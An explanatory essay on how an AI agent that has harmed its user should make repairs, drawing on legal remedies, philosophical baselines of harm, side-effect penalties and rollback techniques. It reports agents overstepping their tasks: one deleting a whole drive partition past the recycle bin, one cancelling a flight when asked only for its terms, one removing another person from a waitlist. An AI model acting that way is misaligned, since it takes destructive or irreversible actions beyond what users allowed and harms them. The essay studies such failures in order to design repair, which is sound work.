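# What It Should Mean for an AI Agent to Make a Harmed User Whole

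## The question, the terms and a worked example

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, in software or in the world, on someone's behalf. Agents now book travel, answer email, edit files and run code, and some hold the passwords and card details of the people they work for. A mistake leaves something changed, such as a missing booking, an empty folder or an unexpected charge. The agent can often still act after the mistake is discovered, and it then needs a goal. It could put things back as they were, arrange for the person to receive money for the loss, or carry on and deliver what the person asked for. Sometimes one action achieves all three. When the goals require different actions, they can differ greatly in cost and in what the person ends up with.

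Courts have faced much the same choice for centuries, and lawyers call this subject remedies. Computer scientists have taken it up recently. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent should do once it has caused harm, a problem the paper calls harm recovery.

Public records suggest that repair often fails or never happens. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 publicly reported incidents involving deployed agents. In 42 of them, the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or obtain any meaningful remediation. Some of these cases involved false statements that kept coming back after a correction, and others involved irreversible actions. Google's Antigravity agent, for example, deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache, using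 a command that bypasses the recycle bin. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) covered AI systems of every kind and found some form of remedy in 15% of 1,060 incidents and compensation in 6%. The responsible party made a statement in 51%. Both studies rely on incidents that reached the press, and quiet refunds seldom do, so the true rate of repair is probably higher than these figures.

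### Terms

Definitions of an agent vary. Wang and colleagues require an agent to perceive its environment, reason with some autonomy and act toward goals a user has specified. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree. The *user* is the person the agent acts for. The *operator* is the company or person that deploys the agent. It matters to repair because it can pay or act when the agent cannot.

Xiao and colleagues define AI *harm* as a setback to the interests of an individual or group that results from the design, deployment or use of an AI system. This covers losing something the user already had, such as a file, and missing out on something she would have gained, such as a fee she never earned because the agent booked the wrong day. The definition does not require that anyone was at fault. Identifying a setback means comparing the user's present position with some other state, called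 the *baseline*, and much of the disagreement about repair is about which baseline to use.

The harmed person may also be someone with no part in the transaction. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waitlist and then could not restore that member's place. The simpler case, in which the user is harmed, already raises most of the difficulties.

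A *remedy* is what someone does for a person after a harm or wrong. In law, the word has several meanings. Barnett and Harder, in *Remedies in Australian Private Law*, note that it can refer to a cause of action, a substantive right, a court order or the final outcome of a lawsuit, and that some writers decline to define it. Dedek (2010) observes that the concept puzzles scholars from civil-law systems, which are found in most of continental Europe and have no equivalent term. The underlying question of what the injured person should get is familiar everywhere.

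### Liability and remedy

Liability concerns who must answer for a harm, and remedy concerns what that party, or anyone else, then does about it. Most discussion of agents' mistakes has been about liability. The law firm Morgan Lewis gives a typical example in *AI Concierge Services* (2026). A traveller asks a bot for an oceanfront hotel in Naples, and the bot books a non-refundable room in Naples, Florida, although the traveller is flying to Rome. The firm asks who is liable. If the company behind the bot is liable, it must still decide whether to refund the Florida room or find the traveller a room by the sea in Italy, which may cost much more.

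A dispute between a passenger, Moffatt, and Air Canada illustrates the two questions. In November 2022 Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbot replied that he could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. He bought two flights, for about $590 and $627. The airline's actual policy excluded refunds for completed travel. Air Canada offered him a $200 flight voucher, which he refused, according to another report in the database.

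The tribunal found that the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy. It ordered a partial refund with interest and fees, as the law firm Manatt recounts in *AI Gone Wild*. Other remedies were conceivable after the same finding of fault. A full refund of about $1,217 would have given Moffatt two free flights, and the voucher would have been useful to him only if he flew with Air Canada again.

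A remedy can also be due where nobody has done wrong. Barnett and Harder give the example of Alan, who transfers money to Bertha by mistake. Bertha has breached no duty, yet she must give the money back. This matters for agents because many of their errors are hard to describe as anyone's wrongdoing. The user may have phrased a request ambiguously, or a website may have changed between two steps of a task. We can still ask what would put the matter right before settling who was to blame, although blame may decide who pays for it.

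### Three aims and a fourth measure

*Restoration* returns the user to the state that existed before the harmful act, for example by recovering a deleted file from a backup or reinstating a cancelled booking on its old terms. It repairs the harm *in kind*, meaning that the user gets the thing itself and not its value in money. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can reverse an action only if whatever the reversal requires still exists and is within reach. A deletion that only moves a file to the recycle bin meets this condition, but the Antigravity deletion bypassed the bin and did not. Even complete restoration may not help the user if her circumstances have changed since the harmful act.

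*Compensation* gives the user something equal in value to what she lost, usually money, but doesn't bring back the deleted file or undo the missed flight. Someone therefore has to estimate what the loss is worth, which is easy for a seat on a plane and very hard for fifteen years of family photographs. Money is still the usual starting point in the common-law systems of England, Australia and most of the United States. Barnett and Harder describe compensatory damages as the default remedy for breaches of contract and for torts, which are civil wrongs, such as negligence and trespass, that do not depend on a contract.

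*Fulfilment* gives the user the outcome she asked for, or its value. An agent that booked the wrong flight and then secures the right one has fulfilled the request late. The idea is familiar to contract lawyers, and the American scholars Lon Fuller and William Perdue called the interest at stake the expectation interest. A court can protect it with money or, less often, by ordering the defendant to perform the contract. Fulfilment may leave the user much better off than she was before the agent acted, because she asked for the task hoping to gain from it.

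A *gain-based remedy* is measured by what the wrongdoer gained, not what the victim lost. Common lawyers often call it restitution, confusingly, because international lawyers use that word for restoration. Courts award it most readily against trustees and others who owe a duty of loyalty. How far it should extend is disputed. Weinrib's *Restitutionary Damages as Corrective Justice* argues that a victim should receive the wrongdoer's gain only where it corresponds to an element of the injustice between them, not whenever a gain is wrongful. For AI agents, the question of whether to hand over a gain arises whenever an operator earns something from a transaction that should never have taken place.

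### The ticket example

Mistakes with flights are a realistic test. *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (Direct Message News, September 2026) relays a post by a user of the assistant Instinct who asked for a flight's cancellation terms and found that the assistant had cancelled the flight. The account is second-hand and gives no prices. An invented case with round numbers makes it easier to see how the measures differ.

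A user holds a refundable $400 ticket for a flight on Friday at noon. Her meeting moves earlier, so she asks her agent to switch her to the Friday 8 am flight, which costs $450. A client will pay her $600 if she attends, and the trip has no other purpose. The agent takes the $400 refund and then buys a non-refundable seat for Saturday, also at $450. The operator earns a $20 commission from the airline. By the time anyone notices the error, a Friday noon seat costs $520 and the 8 am seat costs $700.

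Just before she made the request, she held a ticket that she could turn into $400. If the agent had done as she asked, she would have received that $400, spent $450 and earned $600, ending with $550 more cash than she had before the request. Instead, she received the $400 and spent $450 on a seat that is worthless to her, so she has $50 less cash than she started with and no usable ticket.

| What she receives | Calculation | Cost | Where it leaves her |
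|---|---|---|---|
| Cash equal to her earlier position | 400 + 50 | $450 | $400 in cash, no ticket |
| The noon ticket itself | 450 + 520 − 400 | $570 | $0 in cash, a Friday noon seat |
| The money value of the intended outcome | 550 + 50 | $600 | $550 in cash |
| The intended flight itself | price of the 8 am seat | $700 | $550 in cash, after the meeting |
| The operator's gain | the commission | $20 | minus $30, no ticket |

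The $450 compensates her for what she held before, and the $570 restores the ticket. The $120 difference is the rise in the price of a noon seat. It buys her nothing she can use, because the noon flight arrives too late for the meeting. But if the new seat is refundable like the old one, she can return it for $520 and end up with $120 more than she started with.

The next two figures both fulfil her request, in money at $600 and in kind at $700. Either leaves her with the same $550, so the operator would pay $100 more to send her to the meeting than to compensate her for missing it. If the 8 am seat cost $500, the flight would be cheaper. These figures leave out the client, who wanted her there, and any later work that might depend on her attending. The operator can provide the 8 am flight only before it leaves, but can pay the $600 for as long as it has money.

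The $150 difference between the $450 and the $600 is the profit she expected from the trip, a $600 fee less a $450 fare. Whether the operator owes her that profit depends on the baseline.

The $20 commission is far below every measure of her loss. It matters because if the operator pays her $450 and keeps the commission, it has still earned money from a purchase she never wanted.

People often say that a remedy should make the injured person whole, but in this example that could mean several different amounts. *An Essay on Private Remedies* describes the goal as returning people, as nearly as possible, to their "rightful position", the one they would be in if no wrong had occurred. A textbook chapter, *Remedies*, explains that in contract law this means the position that full performance would have produced, which suggests $600 or $700. But someone who sees the agent's error as an intrusion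 on what the user already had, as if a stranger had cancelled her ticket, could use the same words to mean $450 or $570. Someone who has settled on one of these positions must still choose between money and the thing itself.

### How well a court's tools fit an agent

A court and an agent that has made a mistake both deal with a harm after it has happened, and neither can observe what would have happened otherwise. Judges therefore rely on evidence that an outsider can check, such as receipts, market prices and the terms of an agreement, and an agent usually has access to the same evidence. The agent may also catch the error sooner, while seats are still on sale, whereas a judge typically sees the dispute long after the flight has gone.

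The comparison weakens over payment, because a court gives orders to a defendant who has assets and an agent owns nothing. If the agent in the example charges the $700 seat to the user's card, she attends the meeting, collects her $600 and finishes at minus $150, which is $100 worse than if the agent had stopped after its mistake. Four of the five figures are remedies only if the operator, or someone else, supplies the money, and the commission never belonged to the agent.

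Whether an agent can owe anything is also doubtful. In the Air Canada case, the airline owed the duty of care. According to *Rights Remedies and Normative Uncertainty about Justice*, the tort scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky hold that even a human wrongdoer has no duty to pay damages until a court gives judgment, and that the remedy need not follow a strict make-whole principle. An agent attempts repair without a prior judgment. One can avoid the difficulty by treating repair as an objective that designers give the agent, and leaving the duties with the people and companies around it. But then the legal rules lose some of their authority, since courts developed them to settle what one party owes another.

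An agent also lacks a court's independence. The operator controls the system the agent works on and will often be the one to pay, so an agent that picks the remedy is in effect picking on behalf of an interested party.

Finally, other people decide what an agent is allowed to do. In November 2026 United Airlines barred AI agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, 2026). If the 8 am flight in the example were United's, the agent could not buy the seat and would have to tell the user or the operator in time for one of them to buy it.

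## What the user is compared with: the past, or what would have happened

In the ticket example, the cash remedy is $450 on one view and $600 on another, and the difference comes from the baseline.

A *temporal* baseline is the user's position at some moment before the harmful act. A *counterfactual* baseline is the position she would be in now if the act had not happened. Suppose an agent wrongly sends $10,000 to a stranger from a savings account that pays 4% a year, and nobody notices for a year. The user is $10,000 short of where she was and $10,400 short of where she would have been. If she had noticed within an hour, the two figures would have been nearly the same.

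The temporal baseline is easier to establish, because a bank statement or a backup records it, whereas someone has to estimate the counterfactual one.

English law sets damages by comparing the injured person's position with the one she would have been in without the wrong, a rule Lord Blackburn stated in *Rawyards* (1880). Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, reads the later English cases the same way. He acknowledges some disagreement in American law, where many jury instructions refer to returning the injured person to her earlier state.

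### Status quo ante and status quo aliter

Lawyers call the earlier state the *status quo ante*. The legal philosopher John Gardner contrasted it with what he named the *status quo aliter*, in which the victim's life continues as it would have without the wrong. Encarnacion's *Two Standards of Repair* reports that Gardner thought tort damages aim to put a life "back on its previous track", though not necessarily at the same point on the track.

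His reason was that victims may gain things after an injury. A cyclist hit by a careless driver may have had a pay rise by the time her case reaches court. A court that literally returned her to her earlier position would have to take the rise away, and tort damages never require that.

Rescission, by contrast, cancels a contract, and each side hands back what it received, so giving things up is part of the remedy. Gardner considered the status quo ante the right aim for rescission. An agent does something similar when it returns a wrongly ordered laptop for a refund. But if the agent deletes a designer's portfolio, and she wins new clients before anyone recovers it, she needs the portfolio added back to her account as it is now, because rolling the whole account back to an earlier date would erase the new clients' files.

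Gardner also had to explain why the law should return victims to their old track when it could give them the means to start a different and equally good life. According to Penner (2019), in *As if We Were Strangers*, Gardner argued that it is rational to hold on to what one already values, and that security against disruption has value. This argument suits a user who still wants what she had, but it is less convincing if she has since given up the project whose files the agent deleted.

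Encarnacion doubts that repair must stop at either baseline. He tentatively defends *resilient repair*, which leaves the victim better off in some way than before the injury, on the model of kintsugi, the Japanese craft of mending pottery with gold-dusted adhesive. An agent would do this if it recovered a lost folder and then set up backups the user had never had. One objection is that a claim to be made better off has no limit, and Encarnacion suggests that requiring repair to be reasonable and non-punitive could supply one.

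### Three accounts of harm

Philosophers have a similar debate about what harm is. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms someone overall if she would have been better off without it. Hanna finds this account attractive in *Harm* (2015), and Richens, Beard and Thompson describe it as the most widely accepted definition in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). The account resembles the lawyers' *but-for test* of causation, under which an act caused a loss if the loss would not have happened without the act.

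On the *temporal account*, harm requires a change for the worse over time. Perry accepts this requirement. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends the stronger claim that an event harms a person if and only if it makes her worse off than before.

The *non-comparative account*, associated with the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, uses no baseline. It holds that some conditions, such as pain or a broken limb, are bad in themselves, and that putting someone in one of them harms her. This fits bodily injury well but is less useful for a missing file or a lost fee. Without a comparison, it also does not determine how much to pay.

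**A folder that would have been lost anyway.** An agent deletes the only copy of a user's folder at noon. At 12:05 the folder's drive fails from old age. Without the deletion, she would have had the folder for only five more minutes, so on the counterfactual account the agent did her almost no harm. On the temporal account, the agent harmed her by destroying a folder she had, which is closer to what most people would say. Philosophers call this pattern *pre-emption*, because one cause acts before another can.

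In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) still compare what happened with other possible outcomes, but they replace the but-for test. Their method changes the act while holding some facts as they actually were. The drive failure did not destroy the folder, because the folder was already gone. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the deletion, the folder survives, so the deletion counts as a cause of the loss. Thieme handles such cases differently in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, arguing that only some alternative acts are relevant to the question a situation raises for a person's interests.

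Perry discusses a similar case, in which one person wrongly burns down a house moments before a lightning fire would have reached it. Courts have generally awarded the owner nothing, or only the value of those few moments. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), two fires merged and destroyed a house that either could have destroyed alone. The court said that the railway would owe nothing if the other fire was natural, but would owe the full loss if someone had wrongfully set it. By the same reasoning, an operator would owe little for the folder on the dying drive, but would owe its full value if another company's negligent update was about to wipe the drive.

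Perry accepts these results by using a different baseline for each question. He judges whether there was harm by comparison with the past, and usually sets the damages by asking what would have happened otherwise. He admits that a rule based on the status quo ante would be coherent, and says of his own justification, "I wish I had a better one". He also points out that calling full payment a windfall for the owner doesn't settle the matter, because letting the fire-setter off is equally a windfall unless some further argument favours it. Separating the two questions is still useful for agents. An operator may owe almost nothing for the folder, but the user still has good reason to want to know that the agent destroyed it.

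**A benefit the agent failed to deliver.** A user tells her agent to submit a grant application by Friday, and the agent forgets. She was certain to win the grant, which was worth $5,000. She has everything on Saturday that she had on Thursday, so she seems unharmed on the temporal account, but on the counterfactual account she has been harmed by $5,000. Perry considers a similar case from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which kidnappers keep a contestant from a pageant she would have won. Perry argues that the contestant was worse off than before because she had lost the option of entering. The user can likewise argue that she lost the option of applying, if she relied on the agent and let the deadline pass.

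The counterfactual account, by contrast, finds too much harm. It would count an agent's failure to apply for a grant as a harm even if nobody had asked it to apply. Beckers and colleagues address this by counting an outcome as a harm only if it falls below a *default*, a level of well-being that must be justified by the background of the case. They compare a man who decides not to give a friend golf clubs with a diner who decides not to tip a waiter. The causal structure is identical, but American waiters normally receive tips and depend on them, so the tip is part of the waiter's default while the clubs are not part of the friend's. A user who has assigned an agent a task has similar grounds to expect the agent to complete it.

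An operator may owe repair for an undone task even if the user was not harmed. Perry imagines someone who breaks a promise to turn a pirouette. The other person did not rely on the promise and never learns that it was broken. He thinks this violates the other person's right but does not harm them. So showing that the user is no worse off than before is not enough to settle what the operator owes.

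Suppose that in March an agent mistakenly cancels a software licence for which the user had paid $300, and in April she receives an unrelated bonus of $1,000. By May she is $700 better off than before the mistake, so an agent that aimed only to restore her earlier total wealth would find nothing to repair. This is Gardner's objection to using the status quo ante as the baseline. The counterfactual baseline is the position she would be in without the mistake, which includes the bonus, so her loss is $300.

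The example doesn't refute Perry's temporal account either, because he applies it to each interest separately. The licence got worse, and the bonus does not cancel that. He doubts that a person's interests in her body, property, privacy and other things add up to a single quantity.

The comparison is harder when the harmful act itself brings the improvement. In Feinberg's best-known example, a taxi driver crashes through negligence, and his passenger breaks a leg and misses a plane that then crashes, killing everyone aboard. On balance the passenger would have been worse off without the accident, but Perry still calls the broken leg a harm, which matches common sense. Similarly, an agent might sell a user's shares without permission at $50 before the price falls to $30. If the user would have kept them, she is $20 a share better off. She has no financial loss to repair, although she may well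 object to the sale.

### Several counterfactuals

Even someone who accepts the counterfactual baseline must say what would have replaced the harmful act. Feinberg noticed this problem in the case of a doctor who carelessly gives a patient treatment that helps less than it should. The patient is better off than with no treatment but worse off than with competent treatment.

When an agent makes a mistake, we can compare the user's position with where she would be if the agent had done nothing, if it had acted correctly, if she had done the task herself, or if she had never delegated anything. In the ticket example, her cash is now minus $50, and each alternative gives a gap between that figure and what she would have had.

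| What would have happened | Her cash in that case | Gap to make up |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores the request and her ticket expires unused | $0 | $50 |
| Nothing was delegated and she had the ticket refunded | $400 | $450 |
| The agent makes the correct switch | $550 | $600 |
| She makes the switch herself at the same fare | $550 | $600 |

The $50 figure assumes that she trusted the agent, did not check, and could no longer get a refund after the noon flight left. It shows a weakness of using inaction as a baseline. Once an agent has taken charge of a task, doing nothing can also harm the user, which makes the actual mistake look minor by comparison.

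The $450 corresponds to what contract lawyers call the reliance interest. It equals the cash value of the temporal baseline only because nothing else changed after her request. If the airline had cancelled the noon flight and paid each ticket holder $100 on top of the refund, the temporal figure would still be $450, but the counterfactual figure would be $550.

The two $600 figures could also have differed. If she would have been slower than a competent agent, and the 8 am fare had risen to $500 before she bought it, she would have ended with $500 and the gap would be $550. An operator could use this to argue for paying less, but she delegated the task partly to avoid such delays.

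The choice of baseline matters less when the agent strays outside its task. If an agent tidying one folder deletes another, the second folder would have been left alone whether the agent had acted correctly or done nothing. The two baselines differ when the user asked for a change and the agent made the wrong one.

Law often uses the correct-conduct comparison. *Damages for Privileged Harm* (Yelderman, 2020) explains that damages require a comparison with a world in which the defendant complied with the law. Any harm the defendant could have caused lawfully is "privileged", and the award has to account for it. The $450 in the ticket example is similar, because the user would have spent it on the right seat anyway. If the operator refunded the Saturday seat and also paid the whole $600 fee, she would finish with $1,000, $450 more than success would have brought her.

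People can also disagree about which correct act was available. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse collision with a stationary car. The manufacturer compares Bob's injury with the result of that collision, but Bob says the car could have warned him and he could then have swerved to safety. In another case, a hospital's image-reading system misses a tumour that a human would probably have caught. The patient's family wants the outcome compared with what would have happened if a human had read the image. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall and that only outcomes possible under the policy of using it count. The operator of a generally reliable agent could make the hospital's argument after almost any mistake.

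Richens and colleagues also let the comparison vary. They measure harm against a *default action*, which might be a placebo in a drug trial or standard clinical practice in a negligence case. Beckers and colleagues object that if a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the doctor's action is the same as the default action, so the measured harm is zero. This is one reason they prefer a default level of well-being. The same problem arises when an agent follows its instructions perfectly and still leaves the user worse off.

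### Baselines in machine learning

Machine learning researchers met the problem while trying to prevent *side effects*, the needless damage an agent does on the way to its goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical reward. At each step they subtracted a penalty:

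total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The function d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets how much that distance counts. One simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state, but it assigns the same maximum penalty to breaking one vase as to breaking a hundred. The paper instead uses *relative reachability*, which measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach and averages the results. It also compares three choices of baseline.

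The *starting-state baseline* is a temporal baseline, the world as it was when the agent began. Its weakness is that the world also changes for reasons other than the agent's actions. In one simulation, a sushi dish moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent's only task was to reach a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the penalty gave the agent an incentive to prevent it. With relative reachability, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

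The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent no longer has an incentive to interfere. But the agent may undo its own good work, which is called *offsetting*. In the test for offsetting, a vase moved along a belt and would break at the end, and the agent earned 50 points for lifting it off.

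Suppose the agent loses 2 points for every step on which the world differs from the baseline. If it rescues the vase and leaves it safe for the remaining 17 steps, it loses 34 points and finishes with 16. If it collects the 50 points, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, the world may differ from the baseline for only 4 steps, so it loses 8 points and finishes with 42. In the experiments, several versions of the penalty made the agent put the vase back, though versions that counted only irreversible losses did not. An agent repairing a botched errand could fail in the same way. Suppose a user asks it to renew her insurance and update her address, and it renews the policy but enters the wrong address. If it aims to restore the world as it would have been without its intervention, it should cancel the renewal as well as undo the address change.

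The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once, when it lifts the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. This baseline passed both the sushi and vase tests with every measure of distance.

But it is a poor baseline for repair. Once an agent has deleted a folder, its next action is compared with a world where the folder is already missing, so it has no incentive to recover it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes the underlying problem with the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The agent has no reason to close the door, because the open door has become part of the baseline. Closing it is also a form of offsetting, but in this case we want the agent to do it.

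She proposed returning to the original inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains done. The agent would then lose reward by breaking the vase but not by closing the door. Someone must still specify which effects belong to the task. When a commenter suggested that a baseline might distinguish good defaults from bad ones, Krakovna answered that it represents what happens by default, not what should happen. A baseline for repair often has to represent both, as in the ticket example, where the $600 depends on what the agent should have done.

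The 2018 experiments used tiny simulated grids, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that their exact measure was impractical for anything larger. Later work considered the well-being of a particular person rather than the state of the world. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected amount by which the user would have been better off under the default action, counting only the cases in which the action left the user worse off.

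Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give an 80% survival rate, but half of the patients the second treatment kills would have lived without it. Its expected harm is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 deaths per patient, while the first treatment's is zero. An objective based only on survival rates would score the two treatments equally.

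Richens and colleagues therefore subtract harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the value an agent tries to maximise. They imagine an assistant that manages Alice's $80 investment and can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the stake by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. A sufficiently risk-averse assistant reduces or cancels the investment and never makes the trade, because its objective treats ordinary market swings as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant that gives harm enough weight makes the trade. Harm here is measured against leaving the investment alone, and the designer has to specify that default.

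*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the approach to an AI system's beliefs about harm. It proves that outside observers can use the system's behaviour to infer bounds on how much harm the system expects from one decision compared with another. The observers still have to choose which decision is the baseline.

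## Restoring the prior state

Restoration gives the user back the same thing, in the same condition and with the same rights attached. If an agent ships a user's guitar to the wrong buyer, only getting that guitar back will restore her position. Digital things are easier to restore, because an exact copy of a photograph is as good as the original. The copy should keep its date and its place in an album if she relied on them. For a plane ticket, any seat in the same cabin on the same flight is usually enough, as long as she can change or refund it on the same terms.

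The aim of restoring the prior state applies only to what the agent affected. It doesn't require anyone to return the rest of the user's life to how it was, which was Gardner's worry about the status quo ante.

### Restitutio in integrum and rescission

Roman law had a remedy called *restitutio in integrum*, or restoration to the original condition. The praetor, a magistrate with authority over private lawsuits, could use it to set aside a legal act that was formally valid but had an unjust result. He might grant it to someone under 25 who had made a bad bargain through inexperience, or to someone who had agreed to something by mistake or under threat. Because the remedy interfered with valid acts, he granted it only when nothing else would help.

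The phrase has since acquired several meanings. Common-law judges use it for the principle behind damages in negligence, where the injured person normally receives money. In *Graham v. Egan* (1860), a Louisiana court took it more literally. Choosing between awarding a man damages and returning his mortgaged property, it held that returning the property was "precisely what is meant" by the phrase. European patent law applies it to missed deadlines. An applicant who was late despite taking all due care can ask the patent office to treat the deadline as met. That would be an ideal repair for an agent that filed a day late, but only the office can grant it. German law and the international law of state responsibility also put restoration ahead of money.

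The closest equivalent in contract law is rescission, in which each side hands back what it received. Exact return is often impossible, and courts accept this. In *Erlanger v New Sombrero Phosphate* (1878), promoters had sold a company the lease of a phosphate island for twice what they had paid, without proper disclosure. The House of Lords let the company give back the island and recover its money. Lord Blackburn reasoned that a court could adjust for profits and deterioration, and so do what was practically just even if it could not return the parties precisely to where they had been.

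English courts refuse rescission when an innocent third party has since bought the property, or when there is nothing substantial left to return. Rescission also needs a ground, such as a misrepresentation by the other side. In the ticket example, the airline sold the Saturday seat the agent ordered, so the user would normally have no right to return it. The operator would have to buy a new noon seat at the current price, which is why restoration costs $570.

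### The case for putting things back

If a user gets back fifteen years of lost family photographs, nobody has to put a price on them. This avoids pricing errors. It also avoids conflict over the amount, because an operator who will pay for a loss has a reason to value it low.

Restoration also preserves arrangements that the user may never have explained, because an agent can put everything back without understanding why she had it that way. A folder labelled "old" might contain the only signed copy of a lease, and a strange gap in a calendar might be the hour when she visits her father. Money would let her rebuild these things, but she would still have to remember and redo them.

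A third advantage is that success is easy to check. If someone recorded a folder's contents before the damage, a program can compare the recovered folder with that record, file by file, and a complete match shows that the folder has been restored. There is no similar test for whether a user would have won a client if the agent had sent her proposal on time.

### Rollback and its limits

The simplest way for software to restore something is to save a *snapshot*, a copy of its state at one moment, and return to it later, which is called a *rollback*. Databases use a similar idea in *transactions*, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the third change fails, the database discards the first two.

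This works well for changes that take a fraction of a second, but a long transaction holds on to parts of the database that other people need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a *saga*, a sequence of shorter transactions that can interleave with other people's work. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or *compensating transactions* run to amend what the saga has done so far.

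Suppose a saga has steps T1, T2 and T3, and the first two have compensating steps C1 and C2. If T3 fails, the system runs:

T1, T2, T3 (fails), C2, C1

A compensating step offsets the effect of the original step without necessarily recreating the earlier state. The website Enterprise Integration Patterns gives the example of reversing a bank transfer, which restores the balance but leaves both transfers in the record. It also describes compensating for a mailed letter by phoning the customer and asking her to ignore it. Under the law of remedies, the reversed transfer comes close to restoration, while the phone call is weaker. The word "compensating" can mislead here, because in software it need not involve paying for a loss.

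### A booking that fails at the third step

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, use the example of an agent that has to book a flight, a hotel and a car. It books the first two, and then the car booking fails. With some invented prices, the user's account might look like this:

| Action | Account balance |
|---|---|
| Before the task | $2,000 |
| Book the flight for $400 | $1,600 |
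| Book the hotel for $300 | $1,300 |
| Try to book the car, and fail | $1,300 |
| Cancel the hotel for a full refund | $1,600 |
| Cancel the flight, less a $50 fee | $1,950 |

The agent undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones. For instance, a hotel might have given the user a discount for being a passenger on a flight the agent had already booked. To cancel the flight, the agent also needs the confirmation number the airline issued at booking, so it has to log what each step returned.

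Restoring a snapshot would not have helped. It would have returned the agent's records to their state before the task, but the airline and the hotel would still have held the reservations and the user's $700. The agent would also have had no record of the two bookings.

The cancellations can fail too. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction* recommends making each compensating step *idempotent*, meaning that repeating it does no further harm. An agent can safely send "cancel booking 123" twice if it isn't sure the first message arrived, but sending "refund $300" twice might pay out $600.

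Even when everything works, the user is still $50 short, and someone has to pay that to restore her position fully. She also might not have wanted the cancellations, since many people would keep the flight and hotel and take a taxi.

The order of the steps also matters. Microsoft uses the term *pivot transaction* for the step after which a saga can only go forward. If the hotel in this example were non-refundable, the agent would do better to book it last, once it had the flight and the car.

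### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it would take to undo them. Their classes are:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing in the world | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | No exact undo, but a later action makes the result acceptable | Cancelling a ticket for a fee, or correcting a sent email |
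| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting unique data with no backup |

Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" more narrowly than Microsoft does, for actions that leave the world unchanged.

They prove that once a user changes her mind, an agent that has taken a conflicting compensable action can reverse it only at some cost, and an agent that has taken a conflicting irreversible one can't fully satisfy her. Both results follow from the definitions. In practice, a more capable model doesn't help after the fact. A better planner can't unsend an email, but a tool that delays sending would give it time to cancel.

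They also show that an agent need not undo everything. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the user's new instructions, rolls back to just before it, and keeps the work done up to then. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks, this worked about as well as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. An agent repairing its own mistake could use the same method if it knows which step was the mistake.

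The classes in the table are not entirely fixed, so a designer who labels each tool once, in advance, will get some cases wrong. A ticket might be free to cancel today and carry a fee tomorrow. An email with the wrong meeting time is compensable, but the same tool could send a rival company the user's salary offer, and a correction would not undo that disclosure.

### Finding and checking the way back

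Research on agents with lasting memory has mostly neglected the ability to undo. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works and describes rollback as the rarest capability in the life cycle of an agent's stored information. Several systems from 2026 try to provide rollback for an agent's actions.

RAC monitors the agent's actions from outside and logs them. When a step fails, it first retries the step, then looks for an alternative, and finally undoes the completed steps in reverse order. Developers can pair each tool with its opposite, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight", or the system can use a language model to guess the pairs. Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in speed and in the amount of text processed than a leading method that uses a language model to plan recovery.

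Their hardest test, the "Grand Rollback", required an agent to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, the planning method in one, and ordinary agents in none. When the researchers switched to a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every method failed every time. Three runs are too few to compare the methods closely, but the failures with GPT-5.4 suggest that better reasoning does not by itself make agents reliable at undoing their actions.

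RAC also assumes that an action with no known opposite has no side effects. This keeps the system simple, but an agent that emailed a stranger could record a complete rollback while the email is still in the stranger's inbox.

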